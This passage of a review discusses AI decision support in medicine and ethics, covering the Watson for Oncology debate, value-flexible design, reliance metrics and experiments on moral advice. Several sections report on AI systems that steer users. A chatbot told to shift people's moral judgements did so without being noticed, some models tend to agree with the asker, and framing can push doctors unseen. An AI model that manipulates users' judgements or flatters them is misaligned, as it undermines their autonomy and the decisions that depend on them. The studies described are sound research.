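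The table contains other value judgements that are easier to miss. Somebody chose to count survival at five years, not at one or ten, and treated one percentage point of survival as comparable to one point of quality of life. A system that ranks by survival alone still depends on a value judgement, since it gives survival a weight of 100%. A system that learns from experts' past decisions will tend to reproduce the weights those experts used, even though nobody types any in.

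### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

The best-known debate about this concerns Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that suggested treatments for cancer patients. It took details such as age, test results and the stage of the cancer from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them and added anything missing. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it searched more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It then showed the doctor a ranked list of treatments, with recommended ones in green, ones to consider in amber and ones not recommended in red. The doctor could open the research behind each option and read about its side effects.

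The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall criticised this design in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, which she takes to reflect the aim of prolonging life as much as possible. (A treatment can delay a cancer's return without postponing death, so someone also chose which of the two to measure.) Many patients share that aim, but a patient with a terminal illness may prefer palliative care to another round of chemotherapy.

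McDougall objects that the ranking is not based on the particular patient's values, and that nothing on the screen encourages the doctor or the patient to notice that it involves values at all, so they may think the computer has worked out the right answer. She fears that medicine, after spending decades moving away from "doctor knows best", will return to paternalism in the form of "computer knows best".

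She anticipates the reply that doctor and patient can still discuss the list and choose a lower-ranked option. She answers that the patient's values should determine the ranking from the start. If they are considered only after the list is finished, the patient has to argue against an order that somebody else has set. She therefore calls for "value-flexible" systems, which rank the options according to what each patient wants from treatment. Such a system could improve on ordinary practice, since doctors often fail to ask about patients' goals and the software could prompt them to.

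Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher in Copenhagen, replied with three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019):

- McDougall confuses artificial intelligence with machine learning. Watson used machine learning to do calculations beyond human capacity, and calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it was.
- She underestimates personalised medicine. Systems that can process huge amounts of data are better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of each patient's wishes.
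- She fails to separate advice from decisions. Watson supplied evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient still decided.

The objection about terminology does little to weaken McDougall's argument, because the weights in the table would matter just as much if a clerk had worked out the scores by hand. Di Nucci and McDougall also disagree less about personalised medicine than they appear to. Di Nucci agrees that a system like Watson must take account of personal values, and he expects future versions to do it well. McDougall hopes for roughly the same thing, but his expectation doesn't show that the Watson she described was already doing so.

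The distinction between advice and decisions is more important. Di Nucci thinks that patients should take part in decisions but not in producing the evidence, and it would be odd to ask a patient how likely a drug is to work. But a ranking also depends on how much each outcome is worth. The top two rows of the table are evidence, while the scores below them combine evidence with these value judgments, so a doctor who receives only the scores gets part of the decision along with the advice.

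Di Nucci also points out that human doctors have always been able to pressure patients by how they present the options. He hopes that the supposed neutrality of algorithms will counter this, though he adds in a note that algorithms can have biases of their own. He is right that the worry is not new, but a patient can at least ask a doctor why she prefers one treatment, and a fixed weighting affects every patient in every hospital that uses the system.

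He ends with a conclusion he calls surprising. If a system included the patient's point of view in its calculations, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical, and then nobody could responsibly base a shared decision on it. This is hard to reconcile with his second objection, but the problem is real. A doctor who sees only that the mild treatment scored 71 cannot tell whether it works well or whether this patient cares little about survival. The system could solve this by showing the medical estimates separately and letting the doctor and patient change the weights to see how the ranking changes.

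McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had claimed that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decisions, and had never predicted an apocalypse.

### Testing for value flexibility

The philosophers Debrabander and Mertes (2021) address this dispute in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, using Jonathan Pugh's account of rational autonomy. Pugh distinguishes making a decision rationally in the light of one's values (decisional autonomy) from being able to act on it effectively (practical autonomy). Debrabander and Mertes argue that how Watson presented its results could affect decisional autonomy, and how it produced its knowledge could affect practical autonomy. For example, a red label might put a patient off a treatment before she has thought about it. If the research behind the ranking came from patients unlike her,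 she might choose rationally by her own values and still not get the outcome she hoped for.

Debrabander and Mertes also propose testing whether a system like Watson harms autonomy by measuring value-congruence, which is how well the chosen treatment matches what the patient says matters to her. Researchers already use this measure to evaluate patient decision aids, such as leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. If patients who mostly want to stay at home keep ending up with long hospital treatments, that suggests the system is harming their autonomy. Debrabander and Mertes place value flexibility within value-sensitive design, using Pugh's account for the conceptual work, value-congruence for the empirical test, and a range of technical options for the design.

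Some evidence suggests that explicit weighting helps patients. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, covers methods that help patients work out what matters to them. In one method, multicriteria decision analysis, people weight several criteria and score the options against them, much as in the table above. It led to more decisions that matched patients' values than the other methods did, although some of the pooled results varied widely. The review covered decision aids for patients, so it is unclear whether doctors using a treatment-ranking system would see the same benefit.

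Value-congruence is also an imperfect test of autonomy, because a patient can get a treatment that matches her values by luck or because the doctor guessed them without asking. The system may even have produced the match by influencing what she said she wanted. A poor match is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a good match is that there is none.

### Whose autonomy is at stake

The Watson debate is about the patient's autonomy, meaning control over her own life and treatment. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems as a Patient-Power-Up* (Parsons, Adams and Engelberts, 2025) mentions a recent amendment to the Dutch act on medical treatment contracts that is also meant to secure a place for patients' preferences. But the doctor is the one who uses the system, and she could lose her own moral autonomy.

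In the case of the woman with cancer, the weights should mostly come from the patient. A doctor who replaced them with her own would be paternalistic, whether or not she used a computer. But hidden weights harm the doctor too. She may tell the patient in good faith that the intensive treatment is medically best, when it is best only for someone who cares a great deal about survival. In Dworkin's terms, she is applying a principle she has had no chance to take responsibility for.

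A value-flexible system could protect the patient's autonomy without protecting the doctor's. Suppose the patient fills in a questionnaire, the system ranks the treatments by her answers, and the doctor prescribes the top one. The patient's values have determined the ranking, as McDougall wants, but the doctor has made no judgement. She has not asked whether the patient understood the questions, or whether the patient wants the mild treatment mainly because she fears being a burden to her husband. A doctor who asked would be respecting the patient's values because she herself believes she should.

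Other decisions cannot be made by following a patient's preference. An unconscious man may have left no instructions, or two patients may need the same bed. A benefits official has to decide how strong a suspicion must be to justify investigating a family, and the family's preference can hardly settle that. In these cases the values have to come from the user, the organisation or the law.

One objection is that a system that leaves room for the user's values also leaves room for the user's prejudices. Dutch officials did not need a risk score to investigate every applicant with Ghanaian nationality. Even if doctors are not prejudiced, it seems unfair for a patient's chance of an intensive care bed to depend on which doctor is on duty.

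McDougall describes how Alan Borning and colleagues, working on simulation software for disputes about urban development, separated the values the software would support for everybody from those that mattered only to some of the people involved. The software would not favour or rule out any of the second kind in advance, and people could state their own and judge the plans by them. A hospital could similarly build into its system a rule that nationality never counts against a patient, and leave doctors free to decide questions on which conscientious colleagues disagree, such as how long to continue a treatment that will probably fail. The doctors should know which questions the hospital has settled for them, and have some say in settling them.

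### Support that takes account of the doctor's values

Designers of clinical decision support have usually tried to leave room for values by keeping them out of the system, so that it provides facts and risks and the doctor makes the ethical judgements. Hendriks, Willemsen and colleagues (2021), in *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support*, argue that this ideal fails and that a system should help doctors weigh values instead.

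Their argument starts from the common definition of autonomy as the ability to pursue one's own goals, so they judge an influence by whether it helps doctors act on their professional values and the patient's personal ones. They reject defining autonomy as freedom from outside influence, because then nobody would have it, and decision support would be pointless, since its purpose is to influence decisions.

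They then argue that a system can undermine those values even when it leaves the final decision to the doctor. Doctors sometimes react against a recommendation that they feel threatens their freedom, which can make treatment less safe. Leaving out recommendations does not solve the problem, because facts also have to be presented in some way. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, most doctors who read that 90% of patients survived surgery preferred it to radiation. Only half of those who read that 10% died preferred surgery. The two groups are unlikely to have had different professional values, so the wording must have led some of the doctors away from theirs.

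Such choices about presentation are unavoidable in intensive care, where one study counted a median of 1,348 new data points per patient per day, more than any doctor can look at. Selecting the data relevant to stabilising the patient is reasonable for most patients. But when a patient is dying, that selection could delay the doctor in thinking of stopping treatment and relieving pain.

Hendriks and colleagues therefore propose a "value-aware" system, which would learn what the doctor and the patient care about, partly by following the care team's conversations. In their simplest example, a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, so the system would not start the resuscitation protocol by default, but a doctor could still start it easily. The system could also point out when colleagues are pursuing different aims, or raise objections when a team agrees too quickly. Experienced doctors under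 time pressure tend to take the first workable option that occurs to them, so the system could suggest another that fits the patient's wishes better.

The criticism of neutral support is convincing, because even if a screen shows both the survival rate and the death rate, somebody has to decide what else goes on it. It doesn't follow that the system should have a model of the doctor's values, and some proposed uses of that model are worrying. Hendriks and colleagues want designers to use defaults and framing to encourage decisions that fit the values of the team and the patient. If a system reminds a doctor that her patient dreaded ending up on a ventilator, it gives her a reason she can weigh. But if it switches from survival rates to death rates because its model indicates that she favours stopping treatment, it steers her without giving her a reason, even if she would have agreed with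 the result.

A system's model of a doctor's values could also be wrong or out of date, and she would have little chance to notice if the system used it to decide what she sees. This could hinder authentic value-formation, because a doctor who mostly sees options that suit her present values has less occasion to revise them. Showing her the model and letting her correct it would be safer.

The proposal also involves the values of the doctor, the patient and society, and it is unclear what the system should do when these conflict. Hendriks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure whether such a system succeeds. Their article is conceptual, and they did not build or test a system. Three of the four authors worked for Philips Research, which they disclose.

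### Guiding deliberation or steering towards an outcome

In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) focus on the difference between giving a doctor something to weigh and steering her to a result. They searched three databases for English-language publications up to the end of 2023 and found 1,211 after removing duplicates. They judged 34 of these relevant and found another 11 through the reference lists and later citations of those 34. They read all 45 in full, only five of which were empirical, and grouped the claims into themes that emerged from the texts.

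Poszler and Lange distinguish two ways in which a system can influence an ethical decision. A process-oriented system guides the user's deliberation without aiming at any particular answer. It may supply background facts, set out the arguments for each option, prompt the user for reasons or point out a logical mistake. An outcome-oriented system directs the user towards the decision that best fits principles chosen in advance. For example, a tool might recommend how to share out scarce medical resources on the principle that the sickest come first. They call an outcome-oriented system participatory if the user chose the principles and heteronomous if the programmers did. By this classification, Watson was outcome-oriented and heteronomous, at least in how it ranked treatments.

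| Effect | Guiding deliberation | Steering towards an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to reason about the decision | Improves more | Improves less, or suffers |
| Ability to decide by one's own principles | Improves | Declines, even if the user chose the principles |
| Moral deskilling | Less likely | More likely |
| Gaps in responsibility | Smaller | Larger |
| Discovery of new moral values | Remains possible | Becomes harder |
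| Motivation to act on the decision | Depends more on other features, such as how vividly the system shows the people affected | The same |
| Acting ethically in the end | Possible, not assured | Possible, not assured |

These are hypotheses drawn from a mostly theoretical literature, and Poszler and Lange ask other researchers to test them. In one of the few experiments they cite, Ebrahimi and Hassanein (2021) gave users of a data analysis tool demographic details or pictures of the people represented in the data. The users became more aware of the moral side of their task and more motivated to act on it, which suggests that extra information can help.

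The contrast is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Poszler and Lange describe process-oriented features as neutral, but the surgery experiment shows that plain facts can steer people too. Their list of questions to prompt reflection includes whether the user would like to see the decision reported in the newspaper. That question favours the choice that is easiest to defend in public, which is often the system's own recommendation.

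They conclude that companies should avoid outcome-oriented systems where possible, especially those with the programmers' principles built in. Companies that build them anyway should disclose the moral assumptions behind the advice. Users would still have to act on the disclosure. The woman's doctor, for instance, would need to compare the weights with what her patient had told her.

### Two proposals for a moral adviser

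Some philosophers want to go further and build systems designed to help people make moral decisions. Poszler and Lange discuss two such proposals. Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) propose an artificial moral adviser that applies the user's own moral standards. It would take in far more information than a person can, and it would have no interests or passions of its own. It would show the user a range of options and mark the one that best fits those standards. Lara and Deckers (2020) propose an assistant that asks for the user's reasons, points out false factual assumptions and leaves the conclusion to the user. They compare it to a midwife who helps the user give birth to a decision "that is completely theirs". Lara later named a system of this kind SocrAI, after Socrates.

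Suppose an intensive care doctor must decide whether to keep ventilating an unconscious woman who will almost certainly die. The woman left no instructions, and her son is begging for another week. Months ago, the doctor told Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser that she herself gives great weight to avoiding suffering and some weight to relatives' wishes. It now recommends stopping ventilation. Lara and Deckers's assistant might instead ask why the son's wishes should count at all if they are not evidence of what his mother wanted. It might also point out that the doctor may be wrong to believe the woman is in pain, since she is deeply sedated. It would then ask the doctor what she proposes to do.

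The main objection to the adviser is that the values people enter may not be a good guide. Liu and colleagues (2022) call them a "transient and noisy snapshot" of what the user values. The doctor may have answered after a bad week or without a patient like this one in mind. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) add that users may enter the wrong values and then become more consistently wrong.

Bad values are a moral problem, but they don't threaten moral autonomy, which on Dworkin's account a person can have while holding bad principles. The snapshot is a problem for autonomy, because the doctor would be following her past answers when she might judge differently today. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that she can update her answers whenever she likes. But to know that they need updating, she would have to think the case through herself, which is the work the adviser was meant to save her.

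The opposite objection to Lara and Deckers's assistant is that it gives too little direction. Klincewicz argued in 2016 that people often fall short of the morality they could achieve, so a moral AI must tell them what to do as well as help them think. A doctor with a cruel view of old people could answer all the assistant's questions consistently and keep her view. This objection is serious if the aim is to make people better, but weaker if the aim is to preserve their moral autonomy. A hospital can also restrain such a doctor in other ways, including through rules and colleagues.

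A more awkward problem is that somebody has to choose the assistant's questions. Asking about the son might lead the doctor to give his wishes less weight, and she might then feel that she had reached this view alone. Poszler and Lange note a finding by Krügel and colleagues (2023) that people tend to present moral positions suggested by ChatGPT as their own. So the doctor's feeling that she decided for herself is weak evidence that she did. It would help if the assistant also asked questions that favoured the other side, such as what another week would mean to the son and whether it would harm his mother.

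Using the assistant also takes time, which a doctor does not have when a patient's heart stops. It would suit decisions that can wait a few hours, or meetings where doctors review old cases. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is quicker, and could help after the doctor has reached a provisional view. If it then marked a different option, she would have to work out whether she had overlooked something or had changed her mind about what matters.

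## Do users still reject wrong advice?

A doctor who reaches her own answer before consulting a system will sometimes get advice that contradicts it. She should keep her answer if the advice is wrong and change it if she is wrong. Van den Hoven's view implies that users who can see the grounds for advice, and have time to weigh them, are more likely to reject wrong advice than users who can't. Rooksby holds that users who are free to act otherwise are responsible even if they cannot check the system.

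Rooksby's claim is about responsibility, so no rate of rejection could refute it outright. But it assumes that users can turn down advice they do not understand, and if they hardly ever did, their freedom to refuse would mean little. Van den Hoven's view makes a firmer prediction, that explanations and extra time will help users spot wrong advice. If they do not help, then either understanding does not restore judgement or the explanations do not give users understanding.

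### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Many experiments on it borrow a set-up from research on advice between people, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "adviser" and decides how to use it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the adviser's. The weight of advice is what fraction of the way they move towards the adviser's answer, so someone who estimates 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Neither measure shows whether changing the answer improved it.

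*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes two rates that do:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the user's first answer is wrong and the advice is right. It is the share of them in which the user switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the user's first answer is right and the advice is wrong. It is the share of them in which the user keeps the first answer.

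Suppose doctors judge whether each scan in a series shows a tumour, then see the system's answer and decide again. The table covers 100 scans on which their first answer differed from the system's. The second row shows what would happen if they followed the advice 70% of the time without looking at the scan again.

| | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer on right advice | Followed the advice | Right in the end |
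|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who weigh the advice | 24 of 40 (60%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 70 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Doctors who follow it blindly 70% of the time | 12 of 40 (30%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 70 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

The rate of agreement is 70% in both rows, although the first group is right far more often. The doctors in the first group accept nearly all the corrections they need, but they give up a right answer in 16 of the 40 cases where the system is wrong, which the rate of agreement doesn't show.

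People who follow advice blindly are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, so their rates of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice add up to 100%. The rates in the first row add up to 150%, and the extra 50 points come from telling right advice from wrong. An explanation that improves users' judgement should therefore raise this total, but one that only makes them more willing to follow advice will not.

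When a system is very accurate, it can be hard to see whether users still reject its wrong advice. If the system were right in 90 of 100 disagreements with a doctor and she always gave in, she would be right 90 times but would accept all 10 mistakes. Researchers who reported only how often she was right would conclude that she relied on the system very well.

These rates leave out cases in which the user's first answer and the system's advice are both wrong. They also measure accuracy, which is not the same as moral autonomy. A doctor may keep a right answer out of stubbornness, or follow wrong advice because she has good grounds for thinking the system is more reliable than she is. Still, a doctor who is supposed to catch a system's mistakes needs a reasonably high rate of self-reliance, whatever her reasons.

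### Whether explanations help

One might expect explanations to reduce automation bias, since they give users something to disagree with.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with advice based on more than one kind of data. Participants saw either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind of data, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined recommendations and by 3.8 points for separate ones.

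The gain did not come from participants catching more mistakes. When the advice was wrong, they corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be chance, and the margin of error is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If the advice is usually right, explanations that make people slightly more likely to follow any advice would produce this pattern. When the recommendation was split by kind of data, participants corrected wrong advice less often.

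Expertise seems to offer some protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the Prolific participants about 76%. These rates include mistakes they would have made without the AI, but people who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes. Wrong suggestions misled participants whether or not they came with explanations. When the only explanation was written reasoning, the tutors did not do significantly better than the Prolific participants. This may be chance, because the tutors did do better when the AI also highlighted passages in the text.

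Earlier research suggests that explanations may not help people reject wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more willing to accept right advice than explanations that listed the important features. But people who saw examples were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people decided about equally well with and without explanations of an AI's advice.

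One reason may be that people judge an explanation by how it sounds. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without checking whether it is accurate or consistent. A program that has mistaken a harmless shadow for a tumour can still give a fluent explanation for its diagnosis.

Explanations help more when users can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Suppose a system recommends a dose and cites the patient's weight. A nurse can check the chart and see that somebody typed 96 kilos instead of 69. If the system instead cites a pattern in forty measurements over three days, she would have to redo most of the analysis to find a mistake, so she will probably either trust the system or ignore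 it.

This result supports van den Hoven's view more than the failures of explanations weaken it. He never claimed that explaining advice to users would be enough. A user who reads a paragraph of reasons but has nothing to compare it with meets hardly any of his four requirements. But the experiments do suggest that a hospital is wrong to assume its doctors can judge the advice just because its software includes such paragraphs.

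*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the system's explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. People who already distrust a system are more likely to look at the evidence, so this does not show that evidence makes people critical.

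Rooksby's assumption still holds, because participants who received no explanation in the experiment with combined and separate recommendations were free to reject wrong advice and corrected 40% of it. But they failed to correct the other 60%, so the freedom to refuse does little to protect the people affected by a wrong decision.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make users think before they can accept advice. A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure or interface that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out", and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A decision-support system can withhold its advice until the user has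 committed to an answer.

A user who writes down her own answer before seeing the system's advice can tell when the two disagree. If she sees the advice first, she may never form her own view. Answering first may also make her attached to her answer and lead her to reject good advice, so experiments should report how often users reject wrong advice and how often they reject good advice. Researchers who measure relative self-reliance have to ask participants for a first answer, which may make them more careful than users in an ordinary office.

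*AI Watchdog* concludes that forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But it also cites research in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three different forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They failed especially with people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that forcing functions may even worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions doctors who stop paying attention to alerts because they get so many.

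The psychiatric result matters more for decision support than success in a simple puzzle would. Neither a person judging whether a patient is dangerous nor an official judging whether a family has committed fraud can quickly check the answer. A forced pause helps if there is something useful to think about, but an official with no evidence to examine may just pause and then agree with the advice.

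*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes an earlier experiment in which the forcing functions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones participants found frustrating or cumbersome. Participants in an experiment put up with this for an hour, but a doctor who has to enter a provisional decision thirty times a day will look for a shortcut, and typing a single letter into the box may be enough to get past the requirement. A hospital could keep the requirement for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping treatment, and drop it for the rest.

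Showing users more of the AI's working may be an alternative. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and complete solutions reduced it further. That fits the finding about checking, because a complete solution gives users more steps in which to find the mistake.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which advice was wrong. Moral advice is harder to study because people disagree about the answers. The best-known experiment concerns the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person. In the "switch" version, a person can divert the tram onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the person must push a stranger off a bridge to stop the tram. Most people approve of diverting the tram but disapprove of pushing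 the stranger.

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 US residents, who each read one answer and then judged one version of the dilemma. Half the conditions named ChatGPT as the source, and the other half attributed the same text to a "moral advisor".

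The advice affected judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, among participants told that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% of those advised to push the stranger thought it right to do so, compared with 25% of those advised not to. Among participants told that it came from a human adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. So telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

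Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said they would. At least some of them must have mistaken the advice for their own opinion. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held much the same views beforehand, yet the judgements participants said they would have made without advice differed depending on which advice they had read. Only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same way without advice, which suggests that people see this influence more readily in others.

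The experiment had no group without advice, so it measures the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice but not the size of either effect. The analysis also covers only the 767 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. Those who had forgotten the advice were probably less affected by it, so the effect on everyone who read it may be smaller.

Participants might have followed ChatGPT's recommendations because they found its arguments good. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this with the bridge version in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. In May 2023, they reused two of the old ChatGPT answers, and for some participants they deleted the reasons from the answers. They analysed 1,269 people, again only those who remembered the adviser and the advice.

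| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Leaving out the argument made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people follow such advice because any recommendation offers a way out of an unpleasant dilemma, not because of the reasons given. They also think people justify their choice afterwards. Among participants who had followed the advice, those who got it from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who got the same words from a moral adviser, although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority.

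This is good evidence that ChatGPT's particular arguments added little, but weaker evidence that reasons played no part. The dilemma already includes the main reason for pushing, that five people will live and one will die, and most people can work out the main reason against it. A participant who reads only "it would be right" can therefore supply the argument. The plausibility ratings are also indirect evidence, since a sensible sentence may pleasantly surprise people who expect little of a chatbot.

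### Newer studies of moral advice

The models have changed since 2022. Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had learned to recognise the trolley problem and no longer took a side. But a model that recognises a famous dilemma can still miss an ordinary one, such as whether to tell a colleague's manager about a mistake. Updates may also change a model's advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that a later version gave more utilitarian advice than an earlier one on two famous dilemmas, putting more weight on the total number of lives saved.

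*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found, in two studies with 1,925 participants, that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's. However, some decisions were resistant to advice, particularly those based on negative emotions, and participants were no more willing to take a small immediate reward when ChatGPT recommended it. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed advice more, whether it came from an expert or from AI. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also suggests that susceptibility may vary between individuals, but its two preregistered studies did not test which traits matter.

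*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 participants talk to chatbots instead of reading a transcript. They rated moral scenarios, and discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot moved judgements in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the control produced no change. The standardised effects were large, between about 0.7 and 1.6, and two weeks later they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Participants did not notice that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and rated both as equally likeable and convincing.

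The control makes this stronger evidence of influence than the trolley experiments provide. The study is small, though, and the chatbot was trying to persuade people, which a hospital's system should not do. People who judged an act more harshly also did not want a harsher penalty for it. They may have adopted a verdict without thinking through what followed from it, but someone can also reasonably change their mind about whether an act is wrong without changing their mind about how to punish it.

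A user who asks a chatbot once cannot tell whether different wording would have changed its answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing models for this sensitivity by keeping the moral conflict the same and changing how the story is told or the question is put. A user can do a crude version herself by asking again from the other side's point of view, or by asking for the best argument against the advice. Van den Hoven thinks users need to be able to question an adviser, and this gives her some of that ability. It will not help much if the chatbot tends to agree with whoever is asking, a fault that earlier research has found in such models.

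### Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

The trolley and chatbot experiments studied people's opinions of moral scenarios, while researchers in the Netherlands have studied moral advice as part of a job. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) use team design patterns to describe ways people and machines can share moral decisions. Each pattern is a reusable description, in words and simple drawings, of who does what in the team. It lists what the arrangement requires and what may go wrong, so that engineers and ethicists can discuss it before anyone builds it.

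| Pattern | Who notices that a decision is morally sensitive | Who decides | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision-maker | The person, while supervising all the work | The person | They have too much or too little to watch, miss the decision and become a scapegoat |
| Supported moral decision-making | The person | The person, after the machine explains the situation | The explanation sways them unintentionally |
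| Coactive moral decision-making | The machine, which then calls the person | Both together | The handover takes too long or sways the person |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | The machine | The machine, using values that people gave it earlier | It misrepresents those values, or they change |

In one example, a surgeon is about to treat a complication during an operation when a surgical robot reminds her that the treatment would leave the patient with a quality of life he has said he does not want. The reminder supports her decision without making it for her, because she still decides but no longer acts on instinct alone. The same reminder could mislead her if the robot left out that the patient had said this years ago, before he had grandchildren.

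The patterns show that a person can lose control of a moral decision before anyone gives advice, by failing to notice that there is a decision to make. In the coactive pattern, the surgeon depends on the machine to call her. Even if she is excellent at rejecting bad recommendations, she may never see the case in which she should have rejected one.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a simulation of a hospital during a pandemic. Seven people with experience in health care sent patients to intensive care, to a ward or home, while new patients kept arriving and beds ran short. They first worked alone. In the next round a system advised them, then they and the system each handled some of the patients, and finally it decided by itself, using values they had stated beforehand. The researchers asked them to think aloud and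 interviewed them after each round.

With the advisory system, all seven participants felt responsible for the patients and thought their decisions were compatible with their own values. But when the advice differed from their opinion, many took that as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the system represented what doctors generally do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had actually based the advice on the answers of ten non-experts.

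So these professionals' reason for deferring was false. By Scanlon's standard, they were right to want an independent reason to trust the adviser, but nobody gave them a way to find out that theirs was mistaken. They hardly used the explanations because they had no time to read them. One ignored them altogether, believing that the system represented the views of other doctors. One sentence on the screen about where the advice came from could have helped them more than a full explanation of each recommendation.

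The study supports Rooksby on one point. Participants felt responsible when they had discretion, even though they barely looked at the system's reasons, but not when the system decided by itself. However, those who felt responsible were also giving up their own opinions, so feeling responsible is not evidence that someone is judging independently. The study had only seven participants and did not record which advice was wrong, so it cannot show how often they should have refused it.

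Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, report a larger test of the same simulation, with 21 people from outside medicine. They were tested in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds. A medical expert judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Participants complied more often with advice than without it, and most often when they and the system each took some of the patients. Compliance was not significantly better when the system decided alone than when participants worked alone.

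The benefit of advice does not show that anyone rejected bad advice, because a person who blindly accepted decent advice would also have improved. The comparison with the autonomous system does suggest that the people contributed something. Some looked ahead and sent a very ill but fit patient to a ward, against the guidelines, to save the intensive care bed for someone who would need it more. This let them follow the guidelines for more patients overall. However, the comparison does not isolate the people's contribution, because the autonomous system also applied each participant's stated values and the advisory system did not.

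The values participants reported in the questionnaire had no measurable connection with what they decided. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was the problem. They had asked in the abstract whether age, gender, marital status or profession should count, and people may not know what they think until they face a patient. A system that relied on these answers would have represented its users' values poorly.

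The student thesis *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* used a similar triage task to test advice with a known bias. Participants worked with either a biased or an unbiased system, neither of which explained its advice. Those with the biased system did not correct for the bias. The first view predicts this result for people who cannot see the grounds for advice, but no group received explanations, so the thesis cannot show that explanations would have helped.

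Explanations of a different kind did change what people did in a simulated firefighting task. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 participants work with a robot that searched a burning building. The robot made some decisions itself and left the more morally sensitive ones to the participant, who could also take over any decision from the robot. One decision was whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured person. Some participants learned which features had led the robot to keep or hand over a decision, some learned what the decision might lead to, and some got no further information.

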